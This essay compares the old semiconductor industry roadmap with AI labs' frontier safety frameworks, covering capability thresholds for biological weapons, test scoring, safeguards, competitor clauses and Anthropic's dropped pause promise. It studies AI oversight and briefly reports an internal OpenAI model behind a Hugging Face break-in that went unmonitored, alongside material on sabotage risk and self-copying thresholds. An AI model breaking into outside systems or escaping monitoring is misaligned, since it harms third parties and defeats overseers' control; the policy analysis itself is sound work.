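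With fewer firms, a public schedule saves less effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 29 chipmakers has to discuss its plans with 60 suppliers. That takes 1,740 conversations, many of which a public schedule could replace. Eight chipmakers and 30 suppliers need only 240. Suppliers were merging too, so the actual numbers of chipmakers and suppliers both fell. Dan Hutcheson of VLSI Research told Courtland that in the early 1990s suppliers had struggled to find out what chipmakers needed. By 2016, according to SemiWiki, the four remaining logic manufacturers shared little with one another but directed their suppliers themselves.

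But consolidation alone does not explain the timing. Full membership of the Semiconductor Research Corporation had been falling since the early 1990s, yet the roadmap gained contributors between 2003 and 2005. Something else must have made the remaining companies less willing to take part.

### Secret plans and different speeds

Semiconductor Digest wrote in 2016 that every leading company had a "secret internal roadmap" and little reason to compare it with anyone else's. Hutcheson, quoted in Vice's *Moore's Law Gets an Expiration Date*, likewise said that chipmakers no longer wanted to "sit in a room and talk about what their needs are", and compared them to football teams that are friendly early in the season and rough by the playoffs.

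A shared table also reveals more about each company's plans when few companies fill it in. Suppose a working group publishes the average year in which its members expect to adopt a new material. With 20 members, the average reveals little about any one of them. With four, each company can subtract its own answer and work out the average for its three rivals. If only one company plans to adopt early, the earliest date in the table is that company's planned date.

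The leading companies were also no longer advancing at similar speeds. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (July 2016) reported that Intel was introducing new processes more slowly and had delayed its 10-nanometre process. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law: A Status Report* (2017), even the strongest supporters of Moore's law were starting to take three or four years over each node, and several companies planned to skip nodes because of the cost.

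A single date doesn't help suppliers much when their customers move at different speeds. If one chipmaker wants a machine in 2017 and another wants it in 2019, a supplier that plans for 2018 is late for the first and early for the second. The supplier does better to ask each chipmaker when it wants the machine. Each chipmaker has to match its suppliers, as in the date game, but it doesn't need to match other chipmakers.

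Chipmakers had ignored the roadmap's slower dates for years without leaving it, so their different speeds probably mattered only because so few companies remained. Suppliers need one shared date when they have 29 customers, but can keep a separate schedule for each when they have only four.

### When smaller stopped meaning cheaper

For decades, almost every chipmaker could expect the next node to make its products cheaper. The final ITRS report still described this as the ideal. According to HPCwire's summary, each new node should at least halve a chip's area while raising the cost of a wafer by less than 25 percent. At those limits, a chip would cost 0.5 × 1.25, or about 63 percent, of what it did before.

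The saving disappears if the chip shrinks too little to offset the higher cost of the wafer. For example, if a chip's area falls by only 30 percent and the wafer costs 45 percent more, the new chip costs 0.7 × 1.45 = 1.015 times as much as the old one, an increase of 1.5 percent. Khan reports that from 2013 companies presented data at conferences showing that the cost per transistor was rising at nodes below 28 nanometres. Intel maintained that its own costs were still falling.

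Costs rose partly because extreme ultraviolet lithography was late. The industry had expected to use it at the 45-nanometre node. Without it, chipmakers had to split a dense pattern over several masks and print them one after another. Semiconductor Engineering reported 40 to 50 mask layers for a 28-nanometre chip and about 60 for a 14- or 10-nanometre one, and projected 80 to 85 at 7 nanometres.

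Many chip designers therefore stayed with older processes. In the third quarter of 2016, about 10 percent of TSMC's sales still came from processes such as 0.15 and 0.18 micrometres, which dated from around 2000. A table of requirements for the next node was of little use to these customers.

Even the companies that kept advancing were no longer all moving in the same direction. Makers of flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, began to stack memory cells in layers. Samsung built a 64-layer flash chip with features about 32 nanometres wide. Nicky Lu of the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that it stored as much as a flat chip with 13-nanometre features would. This kind of progress was hard to describe in a roadmap organised around ever smaller lengths. The industry also had no agreed successor to the silicon transistor. Between 2001 and 2013 the roadmap's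 editors listed more than 20 candidates and kept adding and removing them.

The customers had also changed. Apple, Google and Amazon brought chip design in-house and wanted chips suited to their own products. "Once upon a time," Gargini told Courtland, "the semiconductor companies decided what the semiconductor features were supposed to be." By 2016 companies such as Apple, Google and Qualcomm increasingly made those decisions. Khan points out that research for such chips is worth less to the rest of the industry. A chip that Google designs for its own software mostly helps Google. By contrast, when IBM developed copper wiring after decades of research, other chipmakers were using it within a few years.

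These changes explain why a single table became less useful. But the Semiconductor Industry Association stopped funding even ITRS 2.0, which was an attempt to adapt the roadmap to the new customers. This suggests that the leading chipmakers preferred having no public roadmap to having a better one.

### Two changes of wafer size

The industry tried to move to larger wafers once before the consolidation and once after it, and only the first attempt succeeded. In 1997 American and Japanese firms set up the International 300 mm Initiative to agree on standards for the new wafers, and the industry made the change, though late. For the next size, 450 millimetres, chipmakers formed the Global 450 Consortium, which stalled after Intel and Samsung pulled out.

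Moving from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers and moving from 300 to 450 both multiply the wafer's area by 2.25, so geometry doesn't explain the different outcomes. The number of companies that could share the cost is a more likely explanation. If 20 chipmakers split the cost of a change equally and two leave, each remaining company's share rises from 5 percent to about 5.6 percent. If four split it and two leave, each remaining share doubles from 25 percent to 50 percent.

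Equipment suppliers had their own reasons to hesitate. A machine that processes large wafers as fast as small ones does 2.25 times the work, so chipmakers need fewer than half as many machines for the same output. Suppliers would have had to pay for new designs in order to sell fewer machines, and they remembered developing their 300-millimetre machines too early. The benefit to chipmakers was probably shrinking too. A lithography machine prints a wafer one small area at a time, so larger wafers take longer, and lithography made up a growing share of the work.

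The roadmap gave a year for the switch to 450-millimetre wafers, and a consortium existed to carry it out, but the plan still failed after two of the largest buyers lost interest.

### Three rivals buy into one supplier

In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 15, 5 and 3 percent of ASML, the Dutch company that led the development of extreme ultraviolet lithography. They also promised ASML about €1.4 billion for research on extreme ultraviolet machines and machines for 450-millimetre wafers. Several consortia had worked on extreme ultraviolet lithography in the early 2000s, and Khan sees the investments as a way for the three companies to concentrate their research.

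Intel, Texas Instruments and Motorola had already bought stakes in a supplier, Silicon Valley Group, in 1995, when the roadmap was at its most influential. That private deal supplemented the public roadmap. After 2013 the leading companies continued to make such deals but dropped the roadmap.

The investments also show that it is much harder for three rich customers to coordinate a whole industry through a private deal than to pay one supplier to solve a hard problem. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines reached volume production at the end of the 2010s, but the company suspended work on machines for 450-millimetre wafers in 2013. A chipmaker can install a new lithography machine alongside most of its existing equipment, though it also needs suitable masks and resist. To use a larger wafer, it has to replace nearly every machine in the factory, so dozens of suppliers have to develop new machines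 at the same time.

ASML took over part of the roadmap's role in another way. All the leading chipmakers depend on it for their most advanced machines, so each can estimate roughly from ASML's delivery dates when its rivals could move to the next generation. This lets rivals coordinate without publishing anything. A small resist maker or university laboratory outside these arrangements learns much less than it could have from the ITRS.

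Shared research moved in the same direction. Gargini writes that when SEMATECH refused in 2000 to build prototypes of new kinds of transistor, the work went to IMEC, a little-known Belgian research centre. IMEC's budget grew from $75 million in 1999 to more than $800 million in 2022. But according to Khan, companies increasingly used IMEC and the Semiconductor Research Corporation as contractors, paying for projects the companies chose themselves. Rivals could still use the same laboratory, but the public benefited less from the results.

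### The roadmaps that remain

The IRDS still covers the next 15 years, and many of the old working-group members stayed on. Its first output, in March 2017, was a set of nine white papers. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported one white paper's forecast that conventional shrinking would keep making chips cheaper until about 2024. The 2022 edition still labelled nodes by their measured half-pitch, so it listed the most advanced processes at about 12 nanometres, regardless of the names their makers used.

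The IRDS has different backers from the ITRS. Gargini names its sponsors as the IEEE and two regional groups, one Japanese and one European. In 2023 its governing committee had members from Europe, Japan and the United States, but none from Korea or Taiwan, which had been among the five regions behind the ITRS. Korea's Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC, two of the three companies that had bought into ASML, therefore no longer had their home industries represented.

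Gargini offers two signs that people still use the roadmap. Its web pages passed a million visits in 2022, and the US government adopted its proposals for organising a new national chip research centre. The visits show that people read the roadmap, but not that any chipmaker plans by it. The research centre is better evidence, but of influence on public spending rather than on company schedules.

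Other roadmaps are also aimed largely at researchers and funders. One covers ways of combining different chips in one package. Another, the Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies (MAPT) roadmap, sets out research needs for chips and packaging and covers the training of engineers. The Semiconductor Research Corporation published it in 2023 with funding from a US government agency.

Companies publish their own dates. In April 2025, for instance, TSMC announced that a process called A14 would go into production in 2028. Chip designers can plan around that date. But unlike the 1997 tables, the announcement did not specify what the makers of resist, masks and etching machines would each have to achieve by then, though TSMC can tell its suppliers privately.

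### Had the roadmap failed or finished its work?

Gargini argues that the roadmap succeeded and that the industry reached every technical goal the ITRS had set in 1998. In 2003, chipmakers introduced silicon with a stretched crystal structure, which speeds up the current. They introduced high-k insulators with metal gates in 2007 and transistors with an upright, fin-shaped channel in 2011. By then, Gargini writes, some people felt that the industry no longer needed the ITRS.

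Gargini ran both roadmaps and has an obvious interest in this version of events. It is also incomplete, since later editions were badly wrong about clock speeds and wafer size. But the new transistors did arrive, and they solved the current leakage that had filled the roadmap's tables with red.

But some in the industry still wanted a shared roadmap, which suggests the old one had not simply finished its work. In 2017 Gargini called on the whole industry to decide together whether to put its resources into next-generation lithography or stacked chips, the kind of question the roadmap had existed to answer. The Semiconductor Industry Association also stopped paying for the ITRS but kept drawing up research priorities with the Semiconductor Research Corporation.

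The roadmap seems to have ended because it lost its most important users. It had suited an industry with dozens of chipmakers that all wanted smaller transistors and could not easily talk to all their suppliers. By 2016 only a few large companies remained at the leading edge. They could deal with suppliers directly, and they had more to lose by revealing their plans. Consolidation was probably the main cause, while rising costs and diverging technical plans help explain the timing. The association's statement is vague enough that these causes could be weighted differently.

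There are only a few leading AI labs, about as many as there were chipmakers that no longer wanted a public roadmap. Having few rivals makes it easier for companies to agree on a plan, but the chip industry's experience suggests that it can also make them less willing to publish one.

The biggest chipmakers do not seem to have suffered much from the change. TSMC and Samsung both brought extreme ultraviolet lithography into production after the ITRS had ended. Smaller suppliers, universities and public funders had more use for an open schedule, but they had never controlled whether the industry kept paying for it.

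## What a capability threshold commits a lab to

Engineers could look up the numbers the chip roadmap required, but an AI lab's framework has few numbers, so what it commits the lab to depends on how people at the lab interpret its words. The lab has discretion over all four parts of a capability threshold: a dangerous ability, a test for that ability, a safeguard the lab must have if a model has it, and somebody who decides whether the model has crossed the line and whether the safeguard is good enough.

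### The ability

Help with biological weapons is a good case for comparing labs, because most frameworks cover it. The research organisation METR first proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023 and has compared them since 2024. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers 12 companies, nine of which set capability thresholds. Here are five of the thresholds for biology, with the July 2026 wording of Anthropic's policy in place of the older text that METR quotes:

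| Developer | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI (High) | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | The tools available in 2021 |
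| Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft (High) | A "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a science education | Develop and deliver a known weapon | Not stated |
| Meta (first outcome) | People of low or moderate skill | Obtain known weapons of medium impact | What people could do without frontier AI |

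The labs use different terms for much the same person. OpenAI calls somebody with a science degree a novice, while Microsoft calls them medium-skilled. The labs also use the same term for different capability levels. If a model made it much easier for an unskilled person to produce a known weapon, Microsoft would rate the model Critical. OpenAI would rate it High, because OpenAI reserves Critical for models that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process without a human.

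Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a new model with the tools available in 2021. A lab that compared each new model with last year's would find less added danger, and could reach the same level of risk in small steps without crossing a threshold. Meta asks how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, which leaves open whether a rival's similar model counts as an alternative.

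None of the five definitions gives a figure for how much help is too much. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of producing a known pathogen from 1 percent to 3 percent. One reader of OpenAI's framework could call that increase "meaningful" because the chance has tripled, while another could disagree because 97 percent of novices would still fail.

### The test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model in September, shows how a lab gets from such words to a verdict. OpenAI assumes that one of a novice's main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing. It therefore tests how well a model can solve problems in laboratory work, and compares the scores with marks based on the performance of human experts. It has four tests for the High threshold, including these three:

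| Test | Questions | OpenAI's mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Astra also beat the mark on the fourth test, making three out of four. OpenAI decided to treat it as High.

Astra often refuses to answer questions about biology. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that safety training does not hide an ability, and this puts Astra above the mark on the 60-question test. Its scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and the mark corresponds to 48 correct answers. If Astra had tried to answer those 16 questions fully, it would have needed to get at least 10 right to reach the mark. That seems likely, since it got 38 of the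 other 44 right, although the questions it refused may have been harder.

Even a high score does not show that a novice could make a weapon with Astra's help. OpenAI calls its marks "indicative" and says that studies of people doing real laboratory work might change its conclusion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. The verdict also depends on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

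Anthropic no longer fixes its tests in advance. Its first policy required a safety buffer, equivalent to a sixfold increase in the scale of training, between the models it tested and the dangerous abilities it was looking for. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. It switched to informal estimates and asked its staff to argue from the available evidence that a model was far enough from each threshold.

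Anthropic had good reasons for the change. A fixed list of tests can miss a new danger, and the best tests change often. But outsiders can no longer know in advance which test result would make Anthropic act.

Any test can also underestimate a model if the testers do not try hard to bring out its full ability. METR found plans for that effort in only seven of the 12 frameworks. xAI's framework, which relies more than most on numerical scores, was not one of the seven.

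### The safeguard

OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair as to the wording, since a filter that stops 90 percent of dangerous requests and one that stops 99.9 percent could both count as sufficient if OpenAI judged them so. Still, OpenAI has to make that judgement before release, while a company without the rule could release a model without considering the question.

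Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For known weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it calls AI Safety Level 3. These include classifiers (AI systems that screen for dangerous content), rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic expects these protections to meet its industry recommendation but does not guarantee that they will.

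The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is wider for models that could help create new kinds of weapon. It recommends that developers protect such a model even against well-funded attackers, with security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For its own part, it promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. A rival that mistook the recommendation for a promise would expect far more than Anthropic has committed to.

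The labs also differ on what happens if a safeguard is not ready:

- OpenAI withholds a High model from release, and requires safeguards for a Critical one even during development.
- Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause, but since version 3.0 it has promised one only under certain conditions that depend on its competitors.
- Meta would stop development if a model reached its critical level and it could not reduce the risk.
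- Google DeepMind has conditions for halting both release and development, according to METR, which was comparing version 3.0 of its framework.

METR found conditions for halting release in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Both counts include Anthropic, based on its 2025 policy.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. The decision needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

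Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers if a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. A finding about biological weapons does not trigger this duty, though the trust can request a review. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

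Most of the discretion lies in the test and the safeguard, because someone has to decide what "meaningful" and "sufficiently" mean in practice. Who decides matters because the people who interpret these words also run the company that wants to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 frameworks and found them too vague to predict companies' decisions or check whether they had kept their commitments. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. By July 2026 several companies had published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

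### If a lab cannot rule the ability out

Tests often don't show clearly whether a model is above or below a threshold. In 2025 OpenAI treated a system that could browse the web and use software as having High capability in biology. The system card, *ChatGPT agent*, says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

OpenAI took the same approach to hacking in 2026. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached that level.

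Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. It decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, although it was becoming hard to be sure. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the analysis it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold.

Both responses are more cautious than waiting for proof, but they make a lab's announcements harder for rivals to interpret. "High" can mean that a model has a dangerous ability or that the lab could not rule it out, and the lab may already treat a model "below the threshold" partly as if it were above it.

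### If two labs' tests disagree

If a second lab gave Astra the same 60 questions and got the same answers, but did not count refusals as correct, it would record a score of 63 percent, below the 80 percent mark. OpenAI counts refusals as correct and records 90 percent, above the mark.

Even if two labs exchanged tests, they would still have to agree on how to count refusals, what score to set as the threshold and how much weight to give each test. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether each argument is adequate.

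### If the definition changes

Anthropic has changed several of its thresholds as its models have improved. In 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. It had concluded that the level of ability it first chose did not require them. Reaching that level would now only prompt more tests and faster preparation.

The biology thresholds changed too. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted by METR, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold used to apply to a model that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Since May 2026 it has applied to a model that a well-funded team could use in place of a rare specialist, one of perhaps only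 hundreds in the world. It is hard to say which version of the higher threshold a model would reach first.

OpenAI dropped the lower two of its four levels in 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that those two levels did not restrict anything but argues that they helped people compare how dangerous different models were.

These changes do not prove that either lab moved a threshold to avoid crossing it. A lab that learns more about a danger should correct its definition, and Anthropic publishes a log of its changes. But a lab whose model is close to a threshold also has a commercial reason to prefer the looser of two reasonable definitions, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason led to a change. A rival that plans around a threshold also has to allow for the threshold changing before any model reaches it.

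### If the model never leaves the lab

Some of these rules may not apply to a model that a lab uses only internally. At OpenAI's High level, for instance, the safeguards against misuse are required only before release. This makes some sense for biological weapons, because the public cannot ask an unreleased model for help, though an employee or someone who stole the model might. Anthropic's risk reports have to cover an unreleased model only if it poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated AI research than earlier models, so an ability to help with biological weapons is not enough by itself.

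Constantin reported that OpenAI had underestimated what the internal model responsible for the Hugging Face break-in could do, and so was not monitoring it. A safeguard that depends on a lab's estimate of a model's ability will be missing whenever that estimate is too low.

OpenAI responded with rules that depend less on such estimates. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. Comparing a new model with an existing one is easier than deciding whether the new model could meaningfully help a novice. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. In September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for the safety documentation it had called for. OpenAI's *Managing frontier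 AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. OpenAI seems to be moving towards rules based on the stage of development, at least for work inside the company.

### A unit, a number and a year

The 1997 roadmap limited alignment errors to 65 nanometres by 1999, which any engineer with the right instrument could check. A capability threshold for biology has no date and no unit for the ability it describes. Only the tests for that ability include numbers, and each lab can choose its own tests.

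Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closer. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two normal ones. If labs normally triple both their training compute and the efficiency of their methods each year, a ninefold gain, then doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. But Anthropic itself has to estimate the overall rate of progress and judge whether AI plausibly caused the increase. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

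Thresholds therefore give labs a shared vocabulary more than a shared schedule. A company that sells classifiers can learn from them that labs will need to block requests about biological weapons, but not when labs will need a better classifier or how good it will have to be. When a lab announces that its model has crossed a threshold, other labs can infer that their own models may soon do the same, but by then they may have little time to prepare.

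The nearest thing to a common unit is a test that several labs could run, with human scores for comparison. SecureBio, an outside organisation, supplied the virology questions in OpenAI's tests and also gave them to 36 experts, who averaged 22 percent. If other labs used the same questions and counted refusals the same way, they could compare their results with Astra's 63 percent. But OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests on which Astra beat the mark, because models may now score too high for the results to show differences between them. A test like this may have to be replaced soon after models pass it, whereas a nanometre is still a useful unit after the chip industry reaches its target.

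## The argument that safety frameworks can coordinate labs

A lab that slows down to make a model safe risks falling behind one that does not. Safety frameworks might reduce this risk. If every lab published what it would do when its models became dangerous, each could expect the others to slow down at about the same point, and none would fall behind by being careful.

### What the first frameworks were for

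METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023 together with Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic. Karnofsky calls the rules in these policies if-then commitments, because a company must adopt the safeguards for a dangerous ability only if its model has that ability. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the rule, since it requires little of companies until then.

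Karnofsky has since described three original aims for safety frameworks. A published rule would push a company to get its safeguards ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. Governments would find it easier to require practices that companies had already tried. And tests tied to particular dangers would help create common knowledge of how dangerous models were. A voluntary industry-wide pause was never a core aim, and Karnofsky does not think of the race between labs as a coordination problem, so people who expect frameworks to coordinate labs expect more of them than he did.

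Others in the industry do want coordination. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

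The labs came closest to a joint promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, but each company could choose its own thresholds.

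Frameworks can coordinate labs only if four things are true:

- labs share reference points, so that each knows what the others would treat as dangerous;
- each lab would accept the cost of care if the others did;
- each can see whether the others are doing what they promised;
- a lab that departs from its framework meets a response that makes the departure costly.

### How far the frameworks converged

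The idea spread quickly, and by early 2026 GovAI counted 12 companies with frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Laws then encouraged companies to use a common format. METR (2025) released a template with blank sections, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice and partly on California's SB 53 and METR's own survey of existing frameworks. METR warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

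Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards the same kind of evidence. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not lead to catastrophe. In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a similar long-term goal, safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

But Anthropic and OpenAI do not set thresholds for the same dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research, but none for hacking. When OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, Anthropic's policy had no equivalent threshold.

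Definitions can differ even within one company. OpenAI warns that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the framework it wrote for regulators. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, on why if-then commitments did not become law. Thomas blames a changed political climate, other companies' limited adoption of the commitments' substance, and the difficulty of setting precise thresholds years in advance.

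OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a more exact reference point. He wants shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

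A lab can calculate perplexity without first deciding what counts as meaningful help to a novice. But two labs can compare their scores only if they use the same text and divide it up the same way, and a model that predicts text well is not necessarily good at designing weapons. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not specified the proposal's first cut-off or the evidence a lab would need to pass it. For now, the frameworks share a format and some vocabulary, but few exact reference points.

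### What labs say they would accept

Leaders of several labs now say they would accept slower progress if their rivals did too. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in AI capability, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Altman reportedly thought a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among labs, combined with government measures to change the labs' incentives.

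Such statements mostly don't bind the labs that make them, so they are weak evidence of what those labs will do. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and a leader has an interest in getting everyone to slow down. But Karnofsky argues that the leader is the most credible party to offer a draw, because a losing lab would want one anyway.

Anthropic has also taken steps that delay its own work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring frontier AI companies to wait 60 to 90 days. If the proposal is sincere, Anthropic would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too.

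### The competitor clauses

The frameworks have competitor clauses, which make a lab's duties depend on what other developers do. Under a clause METR suggested in 2023, a company could continue its work if its rivals posed unacceptable risks and the company had tried everything else, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version's exception, which Mowshowitz quotes, was broader. Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also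 have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a case to the US government for regulation.

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

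Anthropic's current policy replaces its old clause with an appendix that covers three scenarios:

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
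| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, "as far as we can tell", and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has "strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

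A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The two promises to delay therefore do not apply to a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. They also do not apply in a close race with one careless rival.

The new clauses also reverse what happens when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. Under the old policy, it had to keep its strong safeguards unless it concluded that another developer was being careless. Now it has no duty to match careful rivals unless it has strong evidence about all of them. If there are four such rivals, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four will provide it is only about 24 percent.

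If two labs each promised to be careful as long as the other was, they could keep their promises by both being careful or by both being hasty. These conditional promises could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but each lab would still need a reason to expect the other to be careful. Anthropic's promise to delay could help because it does not require a rival to be careful first, but it applies only while Anthropic is in the lead.

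Karnofsky describes the appendix as a way to signal intentions, and thinks solving a coordination problem robustly would take a different mechanism. But he expects that if all the relevant companies took the same approach, such clauses would do a good deal to prevent a race to the bottom.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause whenever it could not put the required protections in place. It kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. But stronger security, meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model, became a recommendation for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic also dropped a promise to explain, for any model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

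Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one lab paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

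Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025, says the old policy worked well when its goals were within reach. It brought many departments together to build strong defences against people who try to trick a model into helping with weapons. The next goals included protecting models from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need this protection within two years, but Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it by a similar amount.

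Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement of risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work, so it was under great pressure to find that the model had not. He does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls.

The evidence was also less clear than the policy's designers had expected. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky feared that a lab that paused on such unclear evidence would look alarmist and give its rivals an advantage.

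Many critics accepted that the old policy was unworkable but objected to how Anthropic had presented it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used its promises to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the labs, said AI companies break expensive safety promises as soon as they have to keep them. He could recall one exception, when Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and chose Google, which had promised an ethics board.

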